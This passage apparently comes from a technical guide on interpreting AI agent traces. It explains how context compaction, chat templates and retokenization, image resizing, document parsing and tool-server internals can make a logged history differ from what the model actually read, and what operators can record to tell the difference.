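On the first action, the agents with a summary made 10.8 more errors per 100 runs on average. They also repeated earlier calls more often, mostly from the second action onwards. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the summary led to more failed or repeated actions among the first three at 344 of the 590 points. In one case, four of five runs with the summary failed because they used variables that the summary described but that didn't exist.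 They then fetched a list of payment requests again. With the original history, none of the first three actions failed or repeated an earlier call.

Min and colleagues also sampled the agent's next action 24 times under different versions of the history, without carrying out the actions. They measured how much the choices differed from those made with the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

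| Recent history | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept in its original form | 0.149 |
| Included in the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

On this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the effect of the original text, since $(0.289 - 0.233)/(0.289 - 0.149) = 0.4$. The researchers couldn't fully separate the possible causes of the loss, which include missing facts, distorted facts and facts the model failed to use. Outsiders can't either, because the released data don't include the text of the summaries.

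These effects may differ in size in commercial coding agents, because the reanalyzed data come from one model and a limit of 4,096 tokens, far below the usual thresholds. But *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found a similar pattern with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Summaries mostly made success less consistent and runs longer, and had less effect on whether the agent could solve a task at all.

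### The break in the example run

In the span shown earlier, call 9 of the example run started from instructions and a summary alone. Suppose now that the harness has more tool definitions and also keeps the latest exchange word for word. The trace viewer joins the messages of all 12 calls into one unbroken conversation. The token counts reveal the break:

| Call | Total input tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|
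| 7 | 47,600 | |
| 8 | 52,900 | +5,300 |
| 9 | 14,300 | −38,600 |
| 10 | 16,200 | +1,900 |
| 11 | 18,500 | +2,300 |
| 12 | 19,400 | +900 |

SyFI TraceLab's strict test would miss this compaction because the input was smaller than 64,000 tokens. For its charts of single sessions, it uses a looser test, in which the input must start at 32,000 tokens or more, fall by at least 8,000 tokens and at least 25%, and then stay low for a few steps. At call 9, the input falls by 73% and stays low.

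This test requires total input, because the cached part falls to zero if the provider's cache expires, even though the total stays the same. It also requires that call 9 belong to the same agent, because a subagent starts with its own short history.

Next, the reader needs the captured input of call 9. It has 9,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, a summary of 1,200 tokens, and 3,500 tokens from the latest exchange, in which the agent read the file `datepicker.js`. The reader can look for each important fact in that text:

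| Fact from before the break | In the input of call 9 | Could the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The date library counts months from 0 | In the summary | Yes |
| The code in `datepicker.js` | Word for word | Yes |
| The names of the two failing tests | The summary has only "two tests fail" | Only by running the tests again |
| The screenshot | One sentence in the summary | The sentence, but not the image |
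| The developer's instruction to leave the shared date module alone | Absent | No |

In call 9, the model then edits the shared date module. It no longer has the developer's instruction, but the viewer shows that instruction above the edit, so the model seems to have disobeyed it. The developer should change how the harness compacts history, for example by keeping all user messages word for word.

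Some harnesses let the agent recover lost text. The harness in *Building an internal agent* saves the earlier context as a file that the agent can open after compaction. A reader of the trace can then check whether the agent opened that file before making an edit. A repeated tool call can suggest that the model had lost the earlier result, but a repeated test run is weak evidence of this because agents often rerun tests after changing code.

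If the trace lacks the input of call 9, the summary may be in the harness's session files. If the summary is encrypted, the reader can confirm that the model still had a fact only if that fact remains in a readable message. The reader can't tell whether the model still had the other facts.

### The compaction event

A harness can prevent both errors by writing a separate event each time it shortens the history. For the example run, the event could look like this:

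```text
event              compaction
position           after call 8, before call 9
method             summary written by the harness
trigger            input above 50,000 tokens
text before        56,400 tokens, stored as ctx_08b
summarizing call   model small-coder, full request stored as req_s1
summary            1,200 tokens, stored as sum_01
removed            messages 1 to 15
kept verbatim      instructions, tool definitions, messages 16 and 17
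first input after  call 9, 14,300 tokens, stored as ctx_09
```

A reader can check the summary against the text from before compaction, which should include the exit code of every command. That text is longer than the input of call 8 because it also contains the latest exchange. The first input after compaction confirms that the harness used the summary as planned.

The example run's count of 12 model calls doesn't include the summarizing call. That call's full request matters because the summarizing model may not have received the whole history. For example, Anthropic's client library removes a pending tool call before it asks for a summary, and the model may request the same tool again later. If the trace doesn't record the summarization, the second request could look like the model's mistake.

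AG2, an agent framework, emits events when compaction starts, completes or fails. The completion event has fields for the events before and after compaction and for token usage. A failure event shows that the history stayed as it was. Operators should keep every summary, because a long session can have several. Docker's context view displays only the most recent one.

If an operator needs a reliable record of compaction on a provider's servers, requesting it explicitly is better than letting it happen automatically. With Anthropic's newer method, the response contains only the compaction block, so the harness can identify exactly where the break is. AWS notes that the summarizing call's tokens appear only in the `usage.iterations` list, which the harness should copy into the event. OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint returns the whole new input, including any messages kept in readable form.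 The harness can save that input and mark the summary as encrypted.

Clearing and cutting need only a smaller event, which contains the identifiers of the affected tool calls and the parts that remain. The main drawback of all these events is the storage they use. In the example run, the text before the compaction takes up about 230 KB, assuming four characters per token. If the trace already records full content, it contains most of that text, and the event needs only references to it.

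## From logged messages to the tokens the model reads

A captured request body contains a list of messages, which the inference server converts into the model's input in two steps. A chat template joins the messages into one string, then a tokenizer splits that string into tokens and replaces each with a number, its token ID. A trace that stores only messages omits both the string and the token IDs.

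### A short message list as tokens

Suppose the example run uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. The message list has one entry, with the role `user` and the text "Fix the date picker". A typical template and tokenizer could turn it into the following sequence (the token counts are invented):

| Part of the string | Source | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A marker that opens a turn, the word `user` and a newline | Template | 3 |
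| `Fix the date picker` | Logged message | 4 |
| A marker that closes the turn, and a newline | Template | 2 |
| A marker that opens a turn, the word `assistant` and a newline | Template | 3 |

Only 4 of the 12 tokens come from the logged message. The model's output starts right after the last part. In a real run, the template also writes out the instructions, tool definitions and earlier tool calls.

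If $M$ is the message list and $\mathrm{enc}$ is the tokenizer, the model's input is $p = \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{Template}(M))$. The template can also have settings that don't appear in $M$. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes a reasoning switch that determines whether the template ends the prompt with a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning or one that closes it. The same messages therefore give two different inputs, and a log of the messages doesn't show which one the model read.

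### Three ways the model's own output changes

The server decodes the model's output tokens into text, separates out any tool call and sends the result to the harness. At the next call, the server normally renders and tokenizes the whole history again, so the model reads a version of its earlier output rebuilt from messages. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's framework for training agents, describes three ways this version can differ from the original.

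One cause is that rendering a whole conversation may not give the same string as rendering its parts and joining them:

$$\mathrm{Template}(A \parallel B) \neq \mathrm{Template}(A) \parallel \mathrm{Template}(B)$$

Here $\parallel$ means joining end to end. A template may add a newline between two messages, or leave out a marker that was there when the model wrote its output. He et al. found that the template of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, can remove an earlier marker that opened a section of reasoning.

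Templates can also remove reasoning. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on an agent that works in a Linux terminal, describes templates that drop all reasoning before the last user message. The agent's harness sends each terminal output as a user message, so each new output can cause the template to drop the reasoning before it. A trace of such a run shows reasoning after every call, and a reader may wrongly assume that the model could still see it. Poolside's models, by contrast, keep all earlier reasoning in the input.

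Another cause is that encoding doesn't always reverse decoding. If the model produced the token sequence $a$, $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(a))$ can differ from $a$, because several token sequences usually decode to the same string. In He and colleagues' example, the model writes "having" as `h` and `aving`, and the tokenizer later splits it into `hav` and `ing`. The text is identical, so the change can't be seen in any message log.

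The third cause is software that parses a tool call and writes it out again. This can change spacing, delimiters or JSON structure, and some parsers also repair invalid syntax. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on another training system, adds that some harnesses insert an empty JSON object where the model gave no arguments, or omit the model's reasoning from the next request.

Parsers can also damage a correct output before anyone logs it. Poolside found that some parsers in the inference server vLLM assumed that each piece of a streamed response contained exactly one token. When a piece contained several, the parser could silently drop the text after a marker and produce an invalid tool call. A developer reading the trace would blame the model for the parser's error. Poolside has since contributed corrected parsers to vLLM.

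In the example run, all three causes could affect the output of call 3, in which the model asks for the project's tests:

| Part of the output | As the model wrote it in call 3 | As the model reads it in call 4 | Did the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Two sentences about the date picker | Absent | Yes |
| The word "having" | `h`, `aving` | `hav`, `ing` | No |
| Tool arguments | `{"cmd":"npm test"}` | `{"cmd": "npm test"}` | Yes, by one space |

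### Why reinforcement learning exposed the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely. To do this, the trainer calculates the probability of each token given everything before it. If the trainer receives `hav` and `ing` when the model produced `h` and `aving`, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose, which RadixArk describes as an update based on "a trajectory that never occurred". This mismatch is easy to miss because nothing crashes and the text looks right when checked.

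The problem grew when engineers began to train models inside the harnesses that customers use. In older systems, the trainer ran the agent loop itself and kept one growing sequence of tokens. A harness such as Codex or Claude Code keeps the history as messages, so the trainer receives only a series of separate inputs and outputs. It can safely join two calls into one training sequence if the input $p_i$ and output $a_i$ of one call form the exact beginning of the next input:

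$$(p_i, a_i) \preceq p_{i+1}$$

When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, an average of 36% of runs stayed in one sequence, and the average run produced 2.4 sequences. Subagents and summaries also split runs, so these figures don't measure retokenization alone, but they show that an agent's successive inputs often don't form one continuous history.

Engineers still have a strong reason to join calls, because otherwise the trainer has to reprocess the same history for every call. In *Polar*, a system that records model calls through a proxy, joining calls reduced the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2 (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

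### Keeping the original tokens

The most direct remedy is a token-in, token-out interface, in which the agent and the inference server exchange token IDs. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent program sends the prompt's token IDs and receives the response's token IDs, with a probability for each token. The program stores the IDs and probabilities with the message. On the next call, it reuses the IDs of the model's earlier outputs and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results.

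This requires an agent program that can handle token IDs, and most existing harnesses send ordinary messages. Miles therefore places a session server between the harness and the model:

1. For the first call, the session server applies the template and tokenizer, then sends the token IDs to the model.
2. It stores the input and output IDs as a checkpoint.
3. When the harness sends its full history again, the session server compares the messages with the stored ones and finds the longest stored history that matches.
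4. It reuses the tokens of that history and tokenizes only what the harness has added.

The model then reads its earlier output exactly as it wrote it. But the harness's request no longer reliably records the input, because the stored tokens take precedence over the messages in the request. How far the two can differ depends on how strictly the session server compares messages. By default, the role, text, reasoning and tool calls must all match. The loosest built-in setting compares only the role and the visible text, which is often empty when the model calls a tool. Two messages that call different tools can then count as a match, and RadixArk warns that the stored history can show a call the agent never made. Since the session server builds the next input from that history, the model would presumably read the false call too.

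RadixArk runs two tests before it supports a model family. The first checks that each new rendering only adds tokens to the end of the previous one, and the second repeats the check with a live model and its parsers. For other models, Miles uses a general method and warns that the resulting tokens may differ from the template's normal output. Miles's session server can't yet handle images.

### Copying sampled tokens into a merged record

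Polar doesn't change how the harness works and repairs the record afterwards. For each call, its proxy stores the messages, the token IDs of the prompt and response, and the response tokens' log-probabilities. To merge several calls, Polar copies the model's outputs from the stored responses and takes everything between them, such as tool results and template markers, from the next call's prompt. It also marks which tokens the model produced, so that the model is trained only on those.

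The trainer then learns only from tokens that the model produced, but the tokens before them may not be the ones that the model read. If the model wrote `h` and `aving` in call 3 and read `hav` and `ing` in call 4, the merged record contains `h` and `aving`, which is the wrong input for call 4. He and colleagues criticize two other frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, for this kind of substitution. They write that Polar avoids it, but from Polar's own description, its merging seems to have the same effect. Agent Lightning joins two calls only if their tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new sequence.

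T1 also keeps the sampled tokens when the next prompt encodes the same text as different tokens. Yang and colleagues checked 1,402 samples and report zero drift among the tokens the trainer learns from. That result covers the model's outputs but does not establish whether each input was exact. The separate record of a particular call is better evidence of what the model read than a merged sequence is.

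### Checking the template against the stored tokens

Keeping the original tokens during training also carries a risk, because the model may learn from one format and then receive another in production, where a chat template builds the prompt. Poolside warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can lead to "significant degradation" in the deployed model.

To prevent this, Poolside added a setting to its production template that inserts the model's original outputs unchanged. After every output during training, Poolside's software renders the whole history with this setting on and checks that the result equals the decoded text of the stored tokens. If the template adds or omits a newline between two messages, the check fails at that step.

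Poolside says that this removes the risk of a mismatch, but the check compares strings, so it can't detect a change from the tokens `h` and `aving` to `hav` and `ing`. It also inserts the model's outputs directly, so it probably wouldn't detect spacing that changes when production software parses a tool call and writes it out again.

### How much the differences matter

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the tokens change but the text stays the same. They calculated two updates for the same version of a model, using the same outputs and scores. One update used the original tokens, and the other used a copy in which they had split some tokens into two. For comparison, they calculated a third update from a different batch of outputs for the same task.

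For two updates $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, their measure is the distance between them divided by their average length:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_1 - \Delta W_2 \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \Delta W_1 \rVert + \lVert \Delta W_2 \rVert\right)}$$

The ratio $R$ is the average $c$ between the original and split versions, divided by the average $c$ between different batches. At $R = 1$, splitting tokens changes the update as much as replacing the data does. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on three-digit addition.

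| Tokens split | $R$ |
|---|---|
| 3%, at random | 0.475 |
| 10%, at random | 0.730 |
| About a third, at random | 0.945 |
| One per output (about 4%), the earliest possible | 0.715 |
| One per output, at random | 0.556 |
| One per output, the latest possible | 0.433 |

An update is therefore quite sensitive to changed tokens. The resulting changes to the updates also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up during training. Dong and Qin didn't test whether that direction persists as the model changes.

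They then checked how often retokenization changes the tokens in practice. They had four models answer addition and school mathematics problems, then decoded the outputs and encoded them again. In the worst case, 106 of 2,048 outputs (5.2%) came back with different tokens. All the high rates came from the smallest model on the mathematics problems; elsewhere the rate was at most 0.39%. In every setting, at most 0.08% of tokens differed, far below the 3% in their mildest experiment. Most of these changes merged tokens, whereas the experiment split them.

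To measure the effect on finished models, Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Their registered analysis excluded two pairs and gave a clearer advantage of 2.9 points, but they point out that the exclusion rule favored that result. Chance also strongly affects this kind of training. When both models in a pair used the original tokens and only the order of the data differed, the differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

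The engineers' warnings sound more serious, but few measurements support them. Poolside gives no figures for the damage from a missing newline. RadixArk says that mismatches degrade the model if left uncorrected, but does not isolate their effect. Yang and colleagues report that the average log-probability gap they use to track mismatch fell from 0.021 to 0.013 when they kept the original tokens and also made the trainer reuse the model's internal routing choices. They didn't test the two fixes separately, so we don't know how much of the drop came from keeping the original tokens.

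These reports mostly concern changes to the text, so they don't contradict Dong and Qin's results. A template that omits a newline can do so at every turn of every run, while a moved token boundary usually affects a few tokens. Dong and Qin tried a few constructed cases of text changes, in which reapplying a template preserved the text in only 2 of 6 conversations and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of 9 cases. Their training measurements don't cover such changes.

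The audit also used short answers to single questions. Agents write much more, including code and tool calls, so their rate of changed tokens could be different. At the highest rate in the audit, about 8 tokens would change in 10,000 written by an agent. For someone reading a trace, it is therefore more urgent to check for missing reasoning or rewritten tool calls. Moved token boundaries matter mainly to people who train models or need to reproduce a call exactly.

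### What to store for an open-weight model

An operator who runs the inference server can record the model's text input directly. For each call, the record should contain:

- the token IDs of the full prompt and the response, as the inference server processed them
- the messages and tool definitions from which the server built the prompt
- a hash of the chat template and the template's settings, with one stored copy of each distinct template
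- the tokenizer's version and a hash of its files
- the names and versions of the parsers, and the raw output before parsing

Token IDs can't be decoded correctly without the right tokenizer, since the same ID can stand for different text in different vocabularies. A model's name doesn't identify the template, because an operator can replace the template without changing the model.

With this record, a reader can test whether the logged messages are an adequate account of a call:

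1. Render the messages with the stored template and settings, and tokenize the result.
2. Compare the token IDs with the stored prompt. If they match, the messages and the template together account for the whole input.
3. If they differ, decode both sequences and compare the text. If the text is the same, only token boundaries have moved. With a token-in, token-out interface this is normal, because the server kept the original tokens.
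4. If the text differs, find the first difference. A missing stretch of reasoning suggests the template, and changed spacing in a tool call suggests a parser or the harness.

Comparing each prompt with the previous prompt and response also shows where the history stopped being continuous. In the example run, this would reveal the compaction before call 9 even if the harness had not recorded it. The stored IDs also make it possible to rerun a call from exactly the same input.

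Storing token IDs takes a moderate amount of space. At four bytes per ID, the 52,900 input tokens of call 8 take up about 212 KB, roughly as much as their text. When a prompt begins with the previous prompt and response, the operator can store just the new tokens and a reference to the earlier ones.

Token IDs need the same protection as prompts, since anyone with the tokenizer can turn them back into text. A privacy filter that searches text for e-mail addresses won't find one stored as token IDs. If an operator redacts the messages but keeps the IDs, the original text can still be recovered from the trace.

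### What users of closed models cannot check

With a closed model, the provider controls the template, the parsers and the final token sequence. If the provider publishes its tokenizer, customers can count the tokens in their own messages, but they still can't reproduce the markers and other text around them. They also can't check whether the template removed earlier reasoning, or whether the previous tool call the model read back was identical to the one it wrote. With Codex, they can't tell what the server does with the encrypted reasoning that the harness sends back.

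The same uncertainty applies to outputs. A customer who receives a malformed tool call can't compare it with the model's raw tokens, so they can't tell whether the model or the provider's parser caused the error. If the error occurs often, the customer can send the same request repeatedly with streaming on and with streaming off. An error that appears only with streaming would suggest a parser fault like the one Poolside found. If the error appears in both cases, the cause remains unknown.

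## Images, documents and audio altered before the model reads them

Images, documents and recordings usually change more than text does on the way to the model. The harness may shrink a screenshot to save tokens, and the provider may shrink it again. A PDF can arrive as extracted text, page images, or both. A trace often holds only the original file, which can show a reader much more detail than the model received.

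| Input | Changes in the harness | Changes at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Cropping, resizing, conversion to JPEG | Resizing, padding, correction of orientation, division into patches |
| Document | Text extraction, conversion of pages to images | The same, plus shortening of long spreadsheets |
| Audio | Resampling, cutting into segments, transcription | Downsampling, merging of channels |

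Some parts of a file never reach the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes on an image's metadata, so the model can't read a capture date stored in the file. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated GIF.

### Image size limits and token counts

Many models process an image as a grid of small squares called patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, each of Claude's patches measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one token. An image of width $w$ and height $h$ therefore takes $\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up.

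Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the company's servers shrink an image if it exceeds a limit on tokens or on the length of its longer side. The servers keep the image's proportions and make it as large as both limits allow, then pad the bottom and right edges until each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. As of November 2026, the limits are 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels for older models.

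Suppose the example run uses one of the newer Claude models, and the harness attaches its screenshot at the full 3,000 by 2,000 pixels:

1. At full size, the image would need 108 × 72 = 7,776 tokens, so the server has to shrink it.
2. The largest size that fits is 2,352 by 1,568 pixels, which takes 84 × 56 = 4,704 tokens. One more pixel of width would require 85 × 57 = 4,845 tokens, which is over the limit.
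3. The scale factor is 2,352 / 3,000 = 0.784, so text 12 pixels high in the original is 9.4 pixels high in the image the model receives.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its newer models, as of October 2026. For most of them, it multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 and rounds up to get the token count. A `detail` setting determines how far the server shrinks the image. Some other models, such as GPT-5.1, shrink the shorter side to 768 pixels and count tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Applying these rules to the same screenshot gives very different results:

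| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Tokens | Height of 12-pixel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,352 × 1,568 | 4,704 | 9.4 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1,344 × 896 | 1,536 | 5.4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, `original` or `auto` | 3,000 × 2,000 | 7,107 | 12 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, `high` | About 1,920 × 1,280 | About 2,900 | 7.7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, `low` | 512 × 341 | 212 | 2 pixels |
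| GPT-5.1, `high` or `auto` | 1,152 × 768 | 910 | 4.6 pixels |

If the date picker shows the month in 12-pixel text, the text shrinks to 5.4 pixels when the image is reduced for an older Claude model, which could then misread it. A developer who opened the original image would find the month legible and blame the model. It is better to judge legibility from the reduced image, viewed at its actual size.

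The same request can also produce a different image after a model upgrade. With `detail` set to `auto`, GPT-5.4 would receive this screenshot at about 1,920 by 1,280 pixels and GPT-5.5 at full size. Providers also change their rules, so a reader of an old trace needs the rules in force when it was recorded. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic gave a single limit of 1,568 pixels or about 1,600 tokens.

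The harness may have shrunk the image before any of these rules apply. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code reduces a 3,456 by 2,234 screenshot to roughly 1,372 by 887 pixels, and users can't change the target size. The rule for older Claude models gives the same size, so newer models may receive less detail than they could accept.

### Clicks on a reduced screenshot

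An agent that operates a screen specifies a click as a pixel position in the screenshot it received. If the harness shrank the screenshot by a scale factor $s$, it has to convert the position before it clicks:

$$(x_{\text{screen}},\, y_{\text{screen}}) = (x/s,\; y/s)$$

Suppose a button is at (2500, 1500) on a screen of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. In the reduced image the button is at (1960, 1176), and the model outputs a click there. The harness divides these coordinates by $s = 0.784$ to get (2500, 1500) and clicks the button. If the harness skips the conversion, it clicks 540 pixels too far left and 324 pixels too high.

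A reader who has only the model's requested position and one screenshot can't tell which of these happened:

| Screenshot in the trace | Where the requested position falls | If the harness converted it | If the harness did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Away from the button | The click hit but looks like a miss | The click missed, and the model seems to have misjudged the position |
| Reduced | On the button | The click hit and looks like a hit | The click missed but looks like a hit |

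The model chose the right place in all four cases. Without the scale factor, a reader may blame the model for a fault in the harness or report a miss that never happened.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes mismatched scales as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. With the tool version current at the time, Anthropic's servers silently shrank oversized screenshots, while the harness still applied click positions at the original scale. The guide recommends drawing the model's clicks on the source screenshots to investigate failures, but this works only if the developer first converts the positions to the original scale.

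The newer version, described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, rejects oversized screenshots, so the harness has to shrink them itself and keep the scale factor. Two other details can mislead a reader:

- On some high-density displays, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinates used for clicking. The harness then has to halve the converted position, which gives (1250, 750) for the button above.
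- The model can zoom in on part of the screen, but it still gives positions in the full screenshot. A reader who draws such a click on the zoomed image will put it in the wrong place.

OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write scripts that operate the screen. The script then contains the click positions and possibly the conversion.

### Effects of resolution and compression on answers

Moderate shrinking often has little effect on average accuracy. On *LENS* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 46.52% of questions correctly at 640 by 640 pixels and 48.13% at 1,280 by 1,280. Larger images brought most models little further benefit. Extreme shrinking can lower accuracy much more. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested three models at decreasing resolutions. All of them got worse, and the accuracy of one fell to 8.68% at 64 by 64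 pixels.

Averages can hide larger effects on tasks that depend on small details, such as finding a button. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a system that crops a screenshot to the relevant region, then locates the target in it. Enlarging the crop threefold raised accuracy by 2.40 percentage points across the 1,581 tasks of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on screens. The enlargement added no information, so a model can fail to use detail that is present in the image.

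A model sometimes does better with a smaller image. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) gave models images of program code, compressed by factors of up to eight. When GPT-5-mini had to identify pieces of code that do the same thing, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 33.2 with plain text and 58.2 with images at twofold compression. The paper suggests that models can infer missing details from context, as people do with blurred text. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the text was legible, and a model can also infer the wrong word.

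JPEG compression can damage an image without changing its pixel dimensions. Anthropic warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used over a million compressed images to separate errors caused by information lost in compression from errors caused by the model's general difficulty with compressed images. They found that adapting the model could reduce only the second kind.

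These studies can't show whether resizing caused a particular mistake. A developer can test that by repeating the call several times with the image as sent and several times with a larger crop of the relevant area.

### Documents as text and page images

What the model receives from a document depends on its file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's servers extract both text and page images from PDFs but only text from Word and PowerPoint files. A chart in a Word file is therefore missing from the input, although a reader who opens the file will see it. For spreadsheets, OpenAI includes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary, so the model may have no way to find an answer in row 1,400.

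A setting that seems unrelated to images can have the same effect. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes an interface on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, where Claude receives page images only if the developer turns on citations. With citations off, Claude gets only the text, and a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens instead of about 7,000.

Gateways can also convert documents. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, sends a PDF to a text recognition service by default if the model can't process PDFs itself. OpenRouter then forwards at most eight of the extracted images to the model, so a report with 20 charts could lose 12 of them.

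The choice of parser, the software that extracts the text, can matter a lot. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared three parsers on the same collection of PDFs. An agent searched the extracted text and answered questions, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in separate runs.

| Parser | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| `ai_parse_document` | 50.4% |
| Docling | 38.4% |
| unstructured.io | 31.1% |

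The lowest-scoring parser cost $2,670 for the whole collection. *ParseBench-2* (2026) tested 19 parser configurations and also found that more expensive ones weren't consistently better. In the OfficeQA Pro test, poor extraction could harm both the search results and the text the model then read. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) tested only whether a search found the right page of a financial document, and warned of noticeable losses with the simple parser PyPDF2.

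But PyPDF2 did about as well as more advanced parsers in *CroissantMiner* (2026), a study of extracting dataset descriptions from research papers. For each of two models, the overall scores with three parsers were within 0.01 of each other. This may be because much of the information is in ordinary prose, which simple parsers handle well. However, there was also no consistent difference between parsers on the fields that relied heavily on tables.

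A parser can ruin a single document even when the average barely changes. In the same study, Docling, on its default settings, turned the letters of a 2009 report into the wrong symbols because the report used old fonts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the resulting text. Someone with only the original PDF would see a normal report and no reason for the refusal.

### Audio

Audio can lose information before the model processes it, even if the trace contains the complete recording. An older edition of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, from April 2025, states that Google reduces audio to 16 kilobits per second and merges all channels into one. If a call recording has the customer on one channel and the support agent on the other, the model can't use the channels to tell them apart as a listener could.

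Google's interface for live conversations expects single-channel audio at 16,000 samples per second, according to *Gemini.Live.Audio* in the documentation of the client library gemini_ex. Many microphones record in other formats, so the harness may have to convert the audio.

Some harnesses cut a long recording into segments, which can split a word at the boundary. Others transcribe the audio with a separate speech model, so the agent's model reads only the transcript and can't recover a misheard name or a sarcastic tone. The token count may show which method the harness used. Google's *Media resolution* gives 25 tokens per second of audio for Gemini 3 and 4, so an hour of audio takes 90,000 tokens, far more than its transcript normally would.

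### Links to images and files

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the harness send a link or a file identifier in place of an image. The provider fetches the file, so even a complete request body contains only the link or identifier. An investigator who opens the link later may find a different picture, for example if it led to a server status chart that updates every hour. The link may also have expired, or the customer may have deleted the uploaded file.

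If the harness downloads its own copy for the trace, the file can still change between that download and the provider's. It is safer for the harness to download the file once, store it and send the same bytes in the request. This makes requests larger, which can be a problem on platforms with size limits.

### The media record

For the screenshot in the click example, a sufficient record could look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

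```text
original          shot_07.png, 3000 × 2000, hash 5e1c90ab
image sent        shot_07s.png, 2352 × 1568, hash a94f27d3
resized by        harness, Pillow 12.0, Lanczos filter, PNG
oversized_image   error
scale factor      0.784, display pixel ratio 1
click requested   (1960, 1176)
click executed    (2500, 1500)
```

A hash of the original image lets an investigator confirm that a file found later is the same one. The image as sent is the best evidence of what the model received. If storage is short and the image was simply resized, recording the exact settings and software version is an adequate substitute for storing the resized image. Anthropic found that common resizing methods gave identical results in its tests. For JPEGs, operators should store the file itself, because another version of the software may compress the image differently.

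The `oversized_image` setting makes Anthropic's servers reject an image they would otherwise shrink. If the harness resizes images itself and uses this setting, the operator knows the provider didn't reduce them further. The server can still convert the format, correct the orientation and add padding. OpenAI's `original` setting gives a weaker guarantee because some models still limit image size when it is used.

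For documents, the record needs the original's hash, the parser's name and version, the full extracted text and any page images. For audio, it needs the converted recording or the transcript, along with the name of the speech model. If the provider does the conversion, the operator can save the model name, date, settings and token count, but usually not the result. Anthropic, for example, converts PDF pages to images at dimensions the customer can't control. An operator who needs to know exactly what the model received from a PDF can extract the text and create the page images in the harness, then send those instead of the PDF.

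## Work done inside tool servers and model providers

A tool-call record normally holds the request the harness sent and the reply it received. In between, a tool server may call other services, retry failed requests, write to a database or reuse an old answer. The harness doesn't record this work, which often happens on another company's machines. Model providers also run web searches and code during a model call, and they withhold most of the model's reasoning.

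### Inside the documentation query

After call 5 of the example run, the agent asks the documentation server how the date library numbers months. Suppose this is an MCP server that does the following:

1. It sends the query to a separate search service, which doesn't answer within two seconds.
2. It retries and gets the addresses of five pages.
3. It takes the text of the first page from its cache, where it saved a copy nine days ago.
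4. It returns the first 3,000 of the page's 14,000 characters. The rest includes a warning that one of the library's functions counts months from 1.

With content capture on, the two sides could record this:

| Event | Client's trace | What the server's trace could add |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Tool name, arguments and start time | Time of arrival |
| The timeout and the retry | Nothing except a total duration of 2.4 seconds | Both requests, the error and the wait |
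| The cached page | Nothing | The use of the cache and the age of the copy |
| The shortened answer | The 3,000 characters | The original length and the rule for cutting |

Someone with only the client's trace sees a slow but successful query. If the agent then uses the function that counts from 1 and gets the month wrong, the model seems careless, although the warning never reached it.

MCP doesn't require a server to report these steps. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server answers a request with an error or with a result, which can have almost any structure. The retry worked, so the reply contains no error for the timeout. The specification's July 2026 revision added caching fields to tool lists and resources, but not to tool results, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Even those fields only specify how long the client may reuse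 an answer, not how old the server's copy is.

Under the new revision, servers can send log messages to the client only if the client asks for them in its request. The revision also deprecates this feature in favor of OpenTelemetry or the server's error output. Operators will therefore increasingly depend on telemetry from the server to learn about retries.

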